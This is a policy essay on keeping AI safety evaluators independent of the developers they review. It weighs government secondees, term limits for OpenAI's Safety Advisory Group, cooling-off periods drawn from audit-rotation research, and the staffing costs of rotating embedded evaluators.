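Governments already test AI models by agreement with developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the British and American AI safety institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo and others. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidate for release. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under these agreements, officials examine a model the company makes available. A government secondee would instead work inside the company, as METR's team does at Anthropic, while a public body kept paying their salary.

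Paying secondees from public funds would remove the dependence on the host that is a problem in the Accenture arrangement. But it could make the revolving door worse, because an AI developer can probably offer a capable official far more than a government can. The patent examiners who favoured future employers were also government staff. Secondees would spend months beside people able to offer them jobs, so a ban on joining the host for some time afterwards would matter more for them than for officials who test models from a government office.

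A guaranteed job to return to should make a secondee more willing to criticize the developer, but only if the home institute can also risk annoying the developer. An institute that relies on voluntary access may fear that a harsh report will lose it the next posting, and a secondee whose promotion depends on that institute would soon learn of the fear. METR has the same problem because it also relies on voluntary access.

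Reporting duties would change more with a government secondee. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to government only in exceptional cases. A government secondee would involve the state from the first day, unless the agreement restricted what they could pass on. This would help if a company ignored a serious warning, since government bodies may have powers to investigate or order a fix. But employees might become more guarded. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see. They also expect the prospect of reports to government to make some developers less willing to take part.

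Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. Officials with security clearances could study dangerous material that a company would hesitate to show a nonprofit. But civil servants usually need permission to publish, and a government may prefer to keep a weakness secret. The public could then learn less from an official inside Anthropic than it does from METR, whose reports Anthropic cannot veto. A secondment agreement could require a public version of each report. Charnock and colleagues note that public bodies already redact sensitive material from published audits in the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries.

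Even if the government employed the people posted to AI companies, a developer could decline a posting or end it early as long as postings were voluntary. Charnock and colleagues add that a voluntary system exposes the developers who take part to legal and reputational risks while sparing those who stay out. Bank supervisors do not depend on an invitation. The main American regulator of national banks keeps staff permanently on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. If a law gave officials the same access to AI companies, they would be inspectors who did not need the company's consent.

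Even when inspection is compulsory, the host can have some say over who inspects it. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer with a similar right could reject an official known for harsh reports, or ask to keep one it liked. A rotation schedule fixed in advance would limit the developer's ability to keep a favored official.

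Government employment therefore helps most with financial dependence, and it could also give evaluators legal authority if legislators granted it. It does little to prevent familiarity bias. Resident nuclear inspectors work for a federal agency, which still limits how long they may stay at one plant. The SEC accountants who missed more errors at clients of their former audit firms were also public employees with no financial stake in the outcome.

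The AI institutes hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute. People with such experience know where to look inside a developer, so an institute would do better to hire them and keep them off work involving their former employer for a few years than to reject them.

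## Fixed terms, rotation and cooling-off in AI company frameworks, laws and proposals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one-year terms for members of the company's Safety Advisory Group. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, chooses the members and may reappoint them. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It advises on releases after reviewing the results of tests for three dangerous capabilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

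This arrangement may limit familiarity, but it gives the person whose plans are under review a say in who reviews them next year.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

Before a release that the framework covers, the group reads reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or the delegate then decides and may accept any remaining risk. They may decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision.

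OpenAI says it uses one-year terms with reappointment because keeping some members preserves "continuity of knowledge and experience" and replacing others brings in "fresh and timely perspectives". The SEC weighed much the same aims when it wrote its rotation rules for audit partners, but it set a maximum length of service and a time-out period. OpenAI's rules on the group contain neither and require no minimum number of newcomers, so the company could reappoint the same people every year.

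The rule for the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, is even looser. The role is "expected to rotate", but the framework gives no interval.

A term limit also does less to prevent familiarity on an internal committee than it does for an outside auditor, because committee members may have worked beside a model's builders for years before joining and return to working with them afterwards. The framework's membership rules do not exclude people who helped build the model under review.

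OpenAI promises in the framework to document the reports that the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. This should make rotation more useful, because a new chair could check what the last one accepted. OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for a release, but its list of planned public disclosures does not include whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

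### Who has served on it

Sandhini Agarwal seems to be the only chair whose name is public. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Agarwal had led the group for two months and had worked at OpenAI for five years. A company spokesperson described a "rotational leadership structure with one-year terms". If the one-year limit applied to the chair, Agarwal's first term ended in about February 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a successor or a reappointment, and the framework does not name the group's members.

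The group still existed in October 2026, when three former employees addressed a letter to it. Its published terms do not seem to have changed. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework after the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 version.

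Because membership is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether or how often OpenAI's chair has rotated, which removes much of a term limit's benefit for independence in appearance.

More is public about the managers of OpenAI's safety teams, who have changed often:

- Aleksander Mądry lost the post of head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had left the role by April 2025 to write software for healthcare.
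- Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024. The Next Web reported Heidecke's departure in July 2026 and named Saachi Jain as interim replacement.
- In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but did not dispute that senior staff in separate teams now handled biological and cyber risks.

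A limit on service could still help OpenAI despite its high turnover, because a scheduled departure has effects that a sudden one lacks. The loan officers in Argentina reported more honestly because they knew roughly when a successor would arrive, and audit firms use the known date to prepare a handover. A manager who might be reassigned at any time has neither that incentive nor a date to plan around, and may also wonder whether an unwelcome judgment would hasten the move. No public evidence shows that this happened in any of the cases above.

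Since the July reorganisation, the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to weigh research delays against safety concerns, and rotating the staff below, however often, does not remove that conflict.

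### What an objection costs under a renewable term

Members of the Safety Advisory Group can stay on only if the chief executive or a delegate approves them each year. This resembles an audit that a company puts out to tender annually. In the experiment by Hatfield and colleagues, auditors pointed out fewer errors when they faced the prospect of rival bids.

A simple calculation shows how the design of a term affects this pressure. Suppose OpenAI's leaders reappoint 80% of members who have not objected to a release, but only 50% of those who have objected that year. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. If there is no limit on the number of terms, a member who never objects can expect four more years:

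0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

A member who objects once has a 50% chance of being reappointed next time. If reappointed, the member serves one more year and can then expect the same four years of further service. Expected future service after an objection is therefore 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5 years, which is 1.5 years less than without it.

The table compares this design with three others. In the third row, the leaders cannot renew the term but can end it early, and they do so after 30% of objections.

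| Design | Cost of objecting in year 1 | In year 2 | In year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, no limit on renewals | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| One-year terms, at most three | 0.54 years | 0.3 years | None |
| Single three-year term that leaders can end early | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | None |
| Single three-year term, protected from early removal | None | None | None |

Capping renewals at three terms removes almost two-thirds of the cost in the first year and all of it in the last. A single long term does no better than the cap if the leaders can remove a member at will. Protection against removal accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

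The Italian audit firms became more cautious in their final three-year term, which is some evidence that people behave differently once they cannot be reappointed. However, the firms were also close to handing over to another auditor, which may also explain the change.

A single three-year term has drawbacks. A member who isn't already close to the teams under review has more time to become so in three years than in one. A poorly chosen member also stays longer. And members may lose interest in their last year, as the departing audit partners did in Winn's experiment.

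The calculation also leaves out a member's job, which is the largest thing they could lose. Members of the group are OpenAI employees, so the company decides their pay and promotion and can dismiss them. A seat protected for three years therefore gives little security to a member who could be dismissed for objecting.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why staff might worry about this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the group and the board's safety committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information and say their contacts with outsiders were within the company's norms. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and nothing in it suggests that any of them had objected to a release as a member of the group. But if employees believe that the limits on safety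 work can change without notice, the length of a committee term will not reassure them.

### Appointment by the board

Letting directors choose the reviewers would also reduce the chief executive's influence. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that works alongside the staff group. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt a release.

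The committee seems to have used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign on OpenAI's restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony, in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, that the committee had delayed model releases. It calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The delays show that the committee can hold up the company's releases, whereas the staff group can only advise. They do not show that the committee's decisions were right.

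The committee was once much closer to management. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and five senior employees, according to Obsolete. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and OpenAI had named Kolter as chair.

Directors also have a weakness, because they learn most of what they know about a model from the people who want to release it. The Preparedness Framework lets the committee demand reports from OpenAI's leaders, but employees who work with the models every day will notice things that never reach a report. In DeAngelo's terms, a staff group is probably better at detecting a problem and a board committee at reporting one.

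OpenAI could combine these strengths by having the board committee appoint the staff group and requiring the committee's consent before the company removes a member from the group or fires them. Members would still have shares and friends in the company, but they would no longer need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their seats.

The appointment of the committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, shows how hard it is to find someone with the right knowledge and no ties. He announced it in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

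Christiano has been away from the company for five years, longer than the period in which the SEC accountants' old loyalties were strongest. Time away does less to prevent self-review. Christiano helped to develop a method and may now have to judge the safety of models that depend on it.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, including OpenAI's. The OpenAI Foundation mentions no waiting period between the two roles. Instead, Christiano will take no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. Such a recusal takes effect immediately and lets CAISI keep the adviser's help on other subjects. It does not separate Christiano from the CAISI staff who evaluate OpenAI, and they may find it awkward to criticise a company with a colleague on its board.

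This does not mean that Christiano will be lenient. On joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI would have to publish who serves on its Safety Advisory Group and for how long.

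### Cooling-off periods for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for independent checks on AI developers. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and that they examine the whole company as well as its models. The auditors would use records and staff interviews to examine how the company makes safety decisions. They could therefore check whether OpenAI's advisory group had rotated its chair and whether the chief executive had followed its advice, even if OpenAI kept the names secret.

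Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- People who moved between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- The field would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

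The length of the wait should depend on the direction of the move. The SEC accountants' record supports a wait of about three to five years before someone who leaves a developer to become an auditor reviews their old employer. For an auditor who moves to a developer, the wait has to make the future job less attractive, and the studies of American government staff give little reason to think a second year adds much to the first.

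The breadth of the restriction matters as much as its length. A ban limited to the audited company would not address bias towards other possible employers, the kind found among patent examiners. But it would keep many more people available than a ban on moving between auditing and the whole AI industry.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years and now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. A three-year ban on auditing former employers would prevent Brundage from auditing OpenAI until October 2027 but would allow an audit of Anthropic today. An industry-wide ban of the same length would rule out auditing either company until then.

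People also move from evaluation bodies to developers. Before joining OpenAI, Jasmine Wang led a team at the British AI institute and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Both bodies have tested OpenAI's models. Cooling-off periods for evaluators could have delayed these moves, depending on what work each person had done. Apollo's team at OpenAI, which started after Balesni's dismissal, may be assessing safeguards that a former colleague worked on. In that case, disclosure would help readers more than a waiting period, because the person with the connection has already left OpenAI.

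Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Unlike waiting periods, the prospect of an inspection could keep auditors working hard near the end of a posting. The body would need the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes provisions on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" for the four organisations it invited in as outside evaluators. OpenAI's published rules for the Safety Advisory Group have no equivalent cooling-off period for employees who move from building a model to judging it.

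### Limits in law

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risk levels, security, incident reports and the legal entities responsible for compliance, and OpenAI must reassess it at least once a year. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. It sets no term, rotation or cooling-off period for anyone in a safety decision role. OpenAI evidently did not think either set of rules required it to publish such limits.

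European law is stricter about audits of online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor may not audit the same company under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years. It must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result.

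This is firm rotation with the same ten-year limit that the European Union sets for financial audits. But Article 37 has no equivalent of the seven-year limit on audit partners, so one person could lead all ten audits. The first audits took place in 2024, which means nobody will see the effect of a compulsory change until the 2030s.

| Text | Status | Who it covers | Rotation, cooling-off or disclosure |
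|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Safety Advisory Group | One-year terms with unlimited renewals; chair "expected to rotate" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Company policy written to meet legal duties | OpenAI's risk management | None for safety decision roles |
| OpenAI's embedded assessment terms | Company protocol | Outside evaluators | Cooling-off and disclosure of conflicts |
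| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Outside auditors of AI developers | Cooling-off in both directions; disclosure of financial relationships |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Law | Organisations that audit large online platforms | Rotation after ten years; 12-month gap before and after related non-audit work |

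## What the measures would cost in expertise

A company that must change its auditor can nearly always find another, and researchers have tried to measure what the change costs. An AI developer that had to change its evaluators would have far fewer people to choose from, so lost working time would probably matter more than higher fees.

### What audit firms and their clients expected

Congress considered compulsory firm rotation while drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but left it out and told its own audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, to study the idea. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) draws on answers from 74 of the larger American audit firms, and from 201 finance chiefs and 191 audit committee chairs at Fortune 1000 companies. From those answers, GAO estimated the extra costs in the first year after a compulsory change of firm:

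| Extra cost | Who bears it first | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Additional audit work | New audit firm | 21% to 39% of a normal year's audit cost |
| Marketing to win clients | New audit firm | 6% to 11% of the first-year fee |
| Choosing the new auditor | Company | 1% to 14% of the first-year fee |
| Helping the new auditor understand the company | Company | 11% to 39% of the first-year fee |
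| Total | | 43% to 128% of a normal year's audit cost |

The percentages for marketing, selection and support apply to a first-year fee that is already higher than normal, so the two increases multiply. The low total is 1.21 × 1.18, or 1.43 times the normal cost, and the high total is 1.39 × 1.64, or 2.28 times. The weighted average of all the answers was an extra cost of 102%, which would roughly double the bill for one year, or add about 10% a year over a ten-year term.

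Large companies could easily afford this, since audit fees averaged 0.04% of operating costs among those whose accounts GAO checked. The loss of knowledge is a more serious objection. Of the firms and companies that gave a view, more than 83% said a new auditor needs two to three years or longer to get to know a client. About 79% thought a serious audit failure was more likely in the early years, much as respondents to the later Dutch survey did.

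Almost everyone surveyed had a reason to dislike the rule. The audit firms stood to lose clients, and Fortune 1000 companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average. About 85% of the firms and 92% of the companies said the costs would exceed the benefits. Most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates GAO interviewed agreed. That makes the general conclusion harder to dismiss, but the percentages in the table are still forecasts by interested parties.

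About 59% of the firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other work near the end of a compulsory term, to win or keep other clients. This answer is more believable than the others because it reflects badly on the firms that gave it. Most of those firms admitted that moving these staff would make an audit failure more likely. An AI evaluation organisation with few experts and a contract about to end would be tempted to do the same.

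Forecasts of this kind can influence policy. Spain adopted a nine-year limit on audit firms in 1988 and dropped it in 1995, before it had forced any company to change auditors. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) quotes an explanation from an official at the Spanish stock market regulator, who did not mention audit quality. The official said that competition had already increased and that companies would have to spend money training a completely new team of auditors.

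### What happened to fees, hours and deadlines

The European reform of 2014 tested the prediction that companies would pay more. Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics' *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), written for the European Commission, found that costs fell for most companies that had not regularly tendered their audits before the reform. Competition for the contracts is a likely reason. In Italy, too, incoming audit firms charged less in their first year, although they worked more hours.

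Audit committee members told the Commission's researchers that rotation had improved audit quality. Auditors agreed, but less strongly. Neither group was neutral, since audit committees help to choose the new auditor and audit firms had lost old clients.

Audit firms seem to have borne much of the burden. *Effects of the 2014 European reform on audit activity, the audit outcome* (Castillo-Merino, Garcia-Blandon and Rodríguez-Pérez) reports interviews with 14 audit partners in Spain between November 2019 and January 2020. The partners described spending more on bids, working longer on first-year audits and retraining staff whenever a client left. Some linked the changes to young auditors leaving the profession, because firms were giving them work outside their usual roles. The partners gave no figures for any of these effects.

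These partners also had an interest in the answer, and the researchers found them through personal contacts or the firms. But their report that clients do not usually exploit a new auditor's ignorance did not support their firms' case. They also thought that routine harmed audits more than familiarity with the client did, and that rotating the partner and the team would be enough to counter that harm. If they are right about routine, giving a reviewer different tasks might restore some attention without moving the reviewer to another organisation.

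Changing only the partner should lose less expertise, since the firm stays, but Litt, Sharma and Tanyi (2017), in *Costs of Mandatory Periodic Audit Partner Rotation*, still found higher fees and later audits in the United States in the year after a partner change. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Hidden Costs of Rotating Auditors* (2016), adds that smaller audit firms passed the cost on to clients. The Big Four mostly absorbed it but took longer to audit their larger clients. The effects recurred at the second and third changes of partner, which suggests that a firm's long experience with a client does not fully replace what the departing partner knew.

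Like the same team's 2014 study of audit quality, this one relies on inferred dates for partner changes. Gipper and colleagues had the actual dates, and their results differed. The later version of their paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found that fees fell and hours rose after a compulsory change, and that both changes reversed over the partner's term. In Australia, *Mandatory partner rotation, audit timeliness and audit pricing* (Azizkhani, Hossain and colleagues, 2021) found higher fees but no delay.

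The hours an auditor works are the best measure of lost expertise, because fees also depend on how hard the two sides bargain. A client can pay less in a year when its auditor works more. An AI developer could get a new evaluator at no extra charge while the evaluator's employer paid for all the time spent learning.

### How many evaluators there are

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to expand its staff of 35 several times over but could not find enough people, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. METR has posted six people to Anthropic, equal to about a quarter of that number.

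METR competes with the developers for these people. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs staff who could otherwise work at a frontier lab, because developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. METR's advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and an older one offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. Ottenheimer (2026) cites a newer vacancy in the critical blog post *METR DFIR Role*, for an expert in investigating cyberattacks, at up to $578,583.

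Impala's nonprofit database entry, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, gives METR's annual budget as about $8.2 million, reported in 2025. METR probably spends well above that now, because paying 25 technical staff the lowest salary in the current advertisement would cost over $7 million before any other expense.

Some evaluators can come from outside AI companies, which eases the shortage. METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes between March and June and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Such recruits have no old loyalty to a developer, but they have more to learn about how developers work.

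Government bodies have different constraints. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly $90,000 below the bottom of METR's advertised range. Many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The American body, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million for the year, which would pay about 20 people at the top of METR's range and leave nothing for computers or offices.

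Nobody seems to have counted how long evaluators stay in their jobs. Some staff at the British institute call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If most people left after two years anyway, a two-year limit on postings would sacrifice little expertise. A long ban on joining a developer afterwards could keep out a great deal of expertise, because it would discourage people who want to serve for a while and then return to industry.

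Evaluators' shareholdings are equally hard to count. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a conflict-of-interest policy, and METR has one too, but neither organisation appears to publish what proportion of its staff own stock in a developer. Selling can be expensive, as one known case shows. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. Requiring every evaluator to sell such shares would remove a strong financial interest, but some former developer staff would refuse the job.

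### A staffing example with invented numbers

Suppose six evaluators work inside an AI developer. Each works at half speed for the first three months, while learning the developer's systems, and at full speed after that. The numbers are invented, but the method would work with real ones. The share of capacity that a team loses to learning is

loss = ½ × months at half speed ÷ months in the post

With a change every year, the loss is ½ × 3 ÷ 12, or 12.5%. The team of six then does the work of 5.25 people. A change every two years halves the loss to 6.25%.

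The result depends heavily on how long newcomers take to learn:

| Time at half speed | Change every year | Change every two years | Change every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5% | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| 6 months | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

If evaluators took as long to become fully effective as auditors say auditors do, yearly rotation would not make sense, because every evaluator would be moved before reaching that point. Three months is more plausible for someone who already knows how to test models and has to learn only one developer's tools. METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March produced useful findings, although on a narrow subject.

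An employer could pay each newcomer to work beside the departing evaluator for a month. This adds about 8% to pay under yearly rotation and about 4% under two-year rotation. One of the newcomer's three slow months then falls before the handover. Under yearly rotation, that cuts the loss of capacity from 12.5% to 8.3%, so the employer pays 8% more to recover about 4% of capacity. The overlap is worth paying for only if the departing evaluator also teaches the newcomer things that would otherwise take much longer to discover.

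Cooling-off periods can cost far more. If every evaluator works for two years and then receives full pay for a year while waiting to join a developer, the employer pays three years' salary for two years' work. To fill six posts, it would be paying nine people at any time. At $400,000 a year each, close to the middle of METR's advertised range, the paid waits would add $1.2 million a year to the $2.4 million paid to the six working evaluators.

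The same wait would add only 25% if evaluators stayed for four years. It would add about 17% after two years of work if only one in three leavers wanted to join a developer they had reviewed and the employer paid only those. A ban limited to the reviewed developer may need no pay, since the person could work for a university, a government or another evaluation group in the meantime.

A time-out period causes an even smaller loss of expertise, for the same reason. An evaluator who must stay away from Anthropic for two years can test another company's models during that time, so METR loses only the knowledge specific to Anthropic.

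### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Each of these designs keeps more expertise in use than replacing a whole team at once, but weakens some part of the protection:

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered changes | Most of the team's knowledge at every handover | A clean break, because newcomers learn from colleagues who accepted the earlier decisions |
| Overlap with a successor | Knowledge that nobody wrote down | Some of the successor's fresh look |
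| Rotation across developers | The evaluator's general skill | Knowledge of one developer, and some protection for its secrets |
| Random assignment | Existing staff, without letting the host choose among them | The best match between a specialist and a task |
| Second review by colleagues off site | The experienced evaluator | A break in the evaluator's own friendships and habits |

Staggering the changes prevents a dangerous drop in the team's capacity, although the average loss stays the same. If all six evaluators changed on the same day, the team would do the work of three people for three months, perhaps just as the developer was preparing a release. With two-year terms and one change every four months, the team would have at most one newcomer at a time and always do the work of at least 5.5 people.

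Developers would also need to stagger changes of evaluators among themselves. Almost all of GAO's respondents, whatever they thought of rotation, wanted to avoid many companies changing auditors at the same time. If several AI developers had to replace their evaluators in the same month, they would compete for the same few dozen people.

An overlap can be shorter than the year or two of shadowing used at some American audit firms. The audit firms in GAO's survey valued access to the previous team and its working papers more than extra checks of their own. To preserve a fresh view, a new evaluator could study the raw evidence and write down any concerns before the month's overlap begins, and only then hear why the predecessor had dismissed them. No experiment has tested this order with AI evaluators, but adopting it would require almost no extra resources.

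Rotating evaluators across developers gives them a long break from each one with little loss of general skill. If four developers took part and each posting lasted two years, an evaluator would return to the first developer after six years away, longer than the five-year time-out for American lead audit partners. The obstacle is secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information restricted to small groups inside the organisation. An evaluator who has seen how OpenAI trains its models might carry that knowledge, even unintentionally, into conversations at Anthropic. Either company could demand a gap between the two postings, and a paid gap would bring back much of the expense of a cooling-off period.

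A single organisation may also have too few specialists for such a cycle. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing bodies form consortia or subcontract when one body lacks the necessary range of skills. METR and Redwood Research already worked together on the incident at OpenAI, and a standing arrangement would let one group supply a replacement for a member of the other's team. This would help less if the two groups share a social circle.

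Random assignment, one part of the Gujarat pollution experiment, works best with a large pool of people who can do the same job. If METR has only two experts on a monitoring system, a developer can guess who will come. A lottery across all 25 technical staff instead might send someone with the wrong skills. Drawing lots among qualified people would still stop a developer from requesting the evaluator it prefers.

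Evaluators' employers could also limit a developer's influence by contract. GAO asked about a contract lasting several years that only the auditor could end, and most companies and audit committee chairs saw no benefit in it. The proposal would have taken away their own power to dismiss the auditor, so their answer is weak evidence of whether it would work. For an embedded team, such a contract would reduce the fear of losing access without losing any expertise, but it would not affect friendships with the developer's staff.

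Second review probably takes the least expert time of any check on the evaluator's judgment. If a colleague outside the embedded team spent two weeks each quarter examining its evidence, the review would take eight weeks a year, or about 2.6% of the working time of a six-person team. That is less than half the loss from rotation every two years. The colleague would still need access to the original material. Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries or analyses for information too sensitive to share directly. A summary would tell the reviewer more, but the reviewer would have to trust the AI system and whoever set it up not to leave out anything important.

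### Whether fast change makes rotation cheaper

Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones).

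This pace narrows the gap between an experienced evaluator and a newcomer. Suppose a developer rebuilds its monitoring software once a year, and even evaluators who know the company well work at half speed for a month while they learn the new version. A newcomer who starts on the day of the rebuild works at half speed for three months, but only two of those months are due to being new. Yearly rotation then reduces capacity by 8.3% instead of 12.5%, so scheduling handovers around major rebuilds would cut the loss by about a third.

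But fast change also makes each week of slow work more harmful. If capabilities advance twice as fast, they advance as far during a newcomer's three months of learning as they previously did in six. A developer might train and start using a new model before the newcomer was working at full speed. Barnes already complains that there are too few evaluators to cover all the work, and any loss of capacity adds to what they leave unexamined.

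That is a good reason to keep the post filled at all times, but a weaker reason to keep the same person in it. Staggered terms can keep the post filled, much as doctors working in shifts cover a hospital ward, as long as someone on the team always knows the current systems.

Losing knowledge that stays useful is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues would monitor fast-changing software continuously with automated tools, and use periodic, deeper assessments for slower-changing matters such as governance and safety culture. Learning which managers play down bad news may take a year, so rotating people out of those deeper assessments loses a lot of expertise, but familiarity is also most likely to do harm there.

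A developer could rotate the people who test models and monitoring software every year or two with fairly little loss of expertise. It could let those who study how managers make decisions stay for perhaps three or four years, and have a colleague from outside check their conclusions more often the longer they stay.
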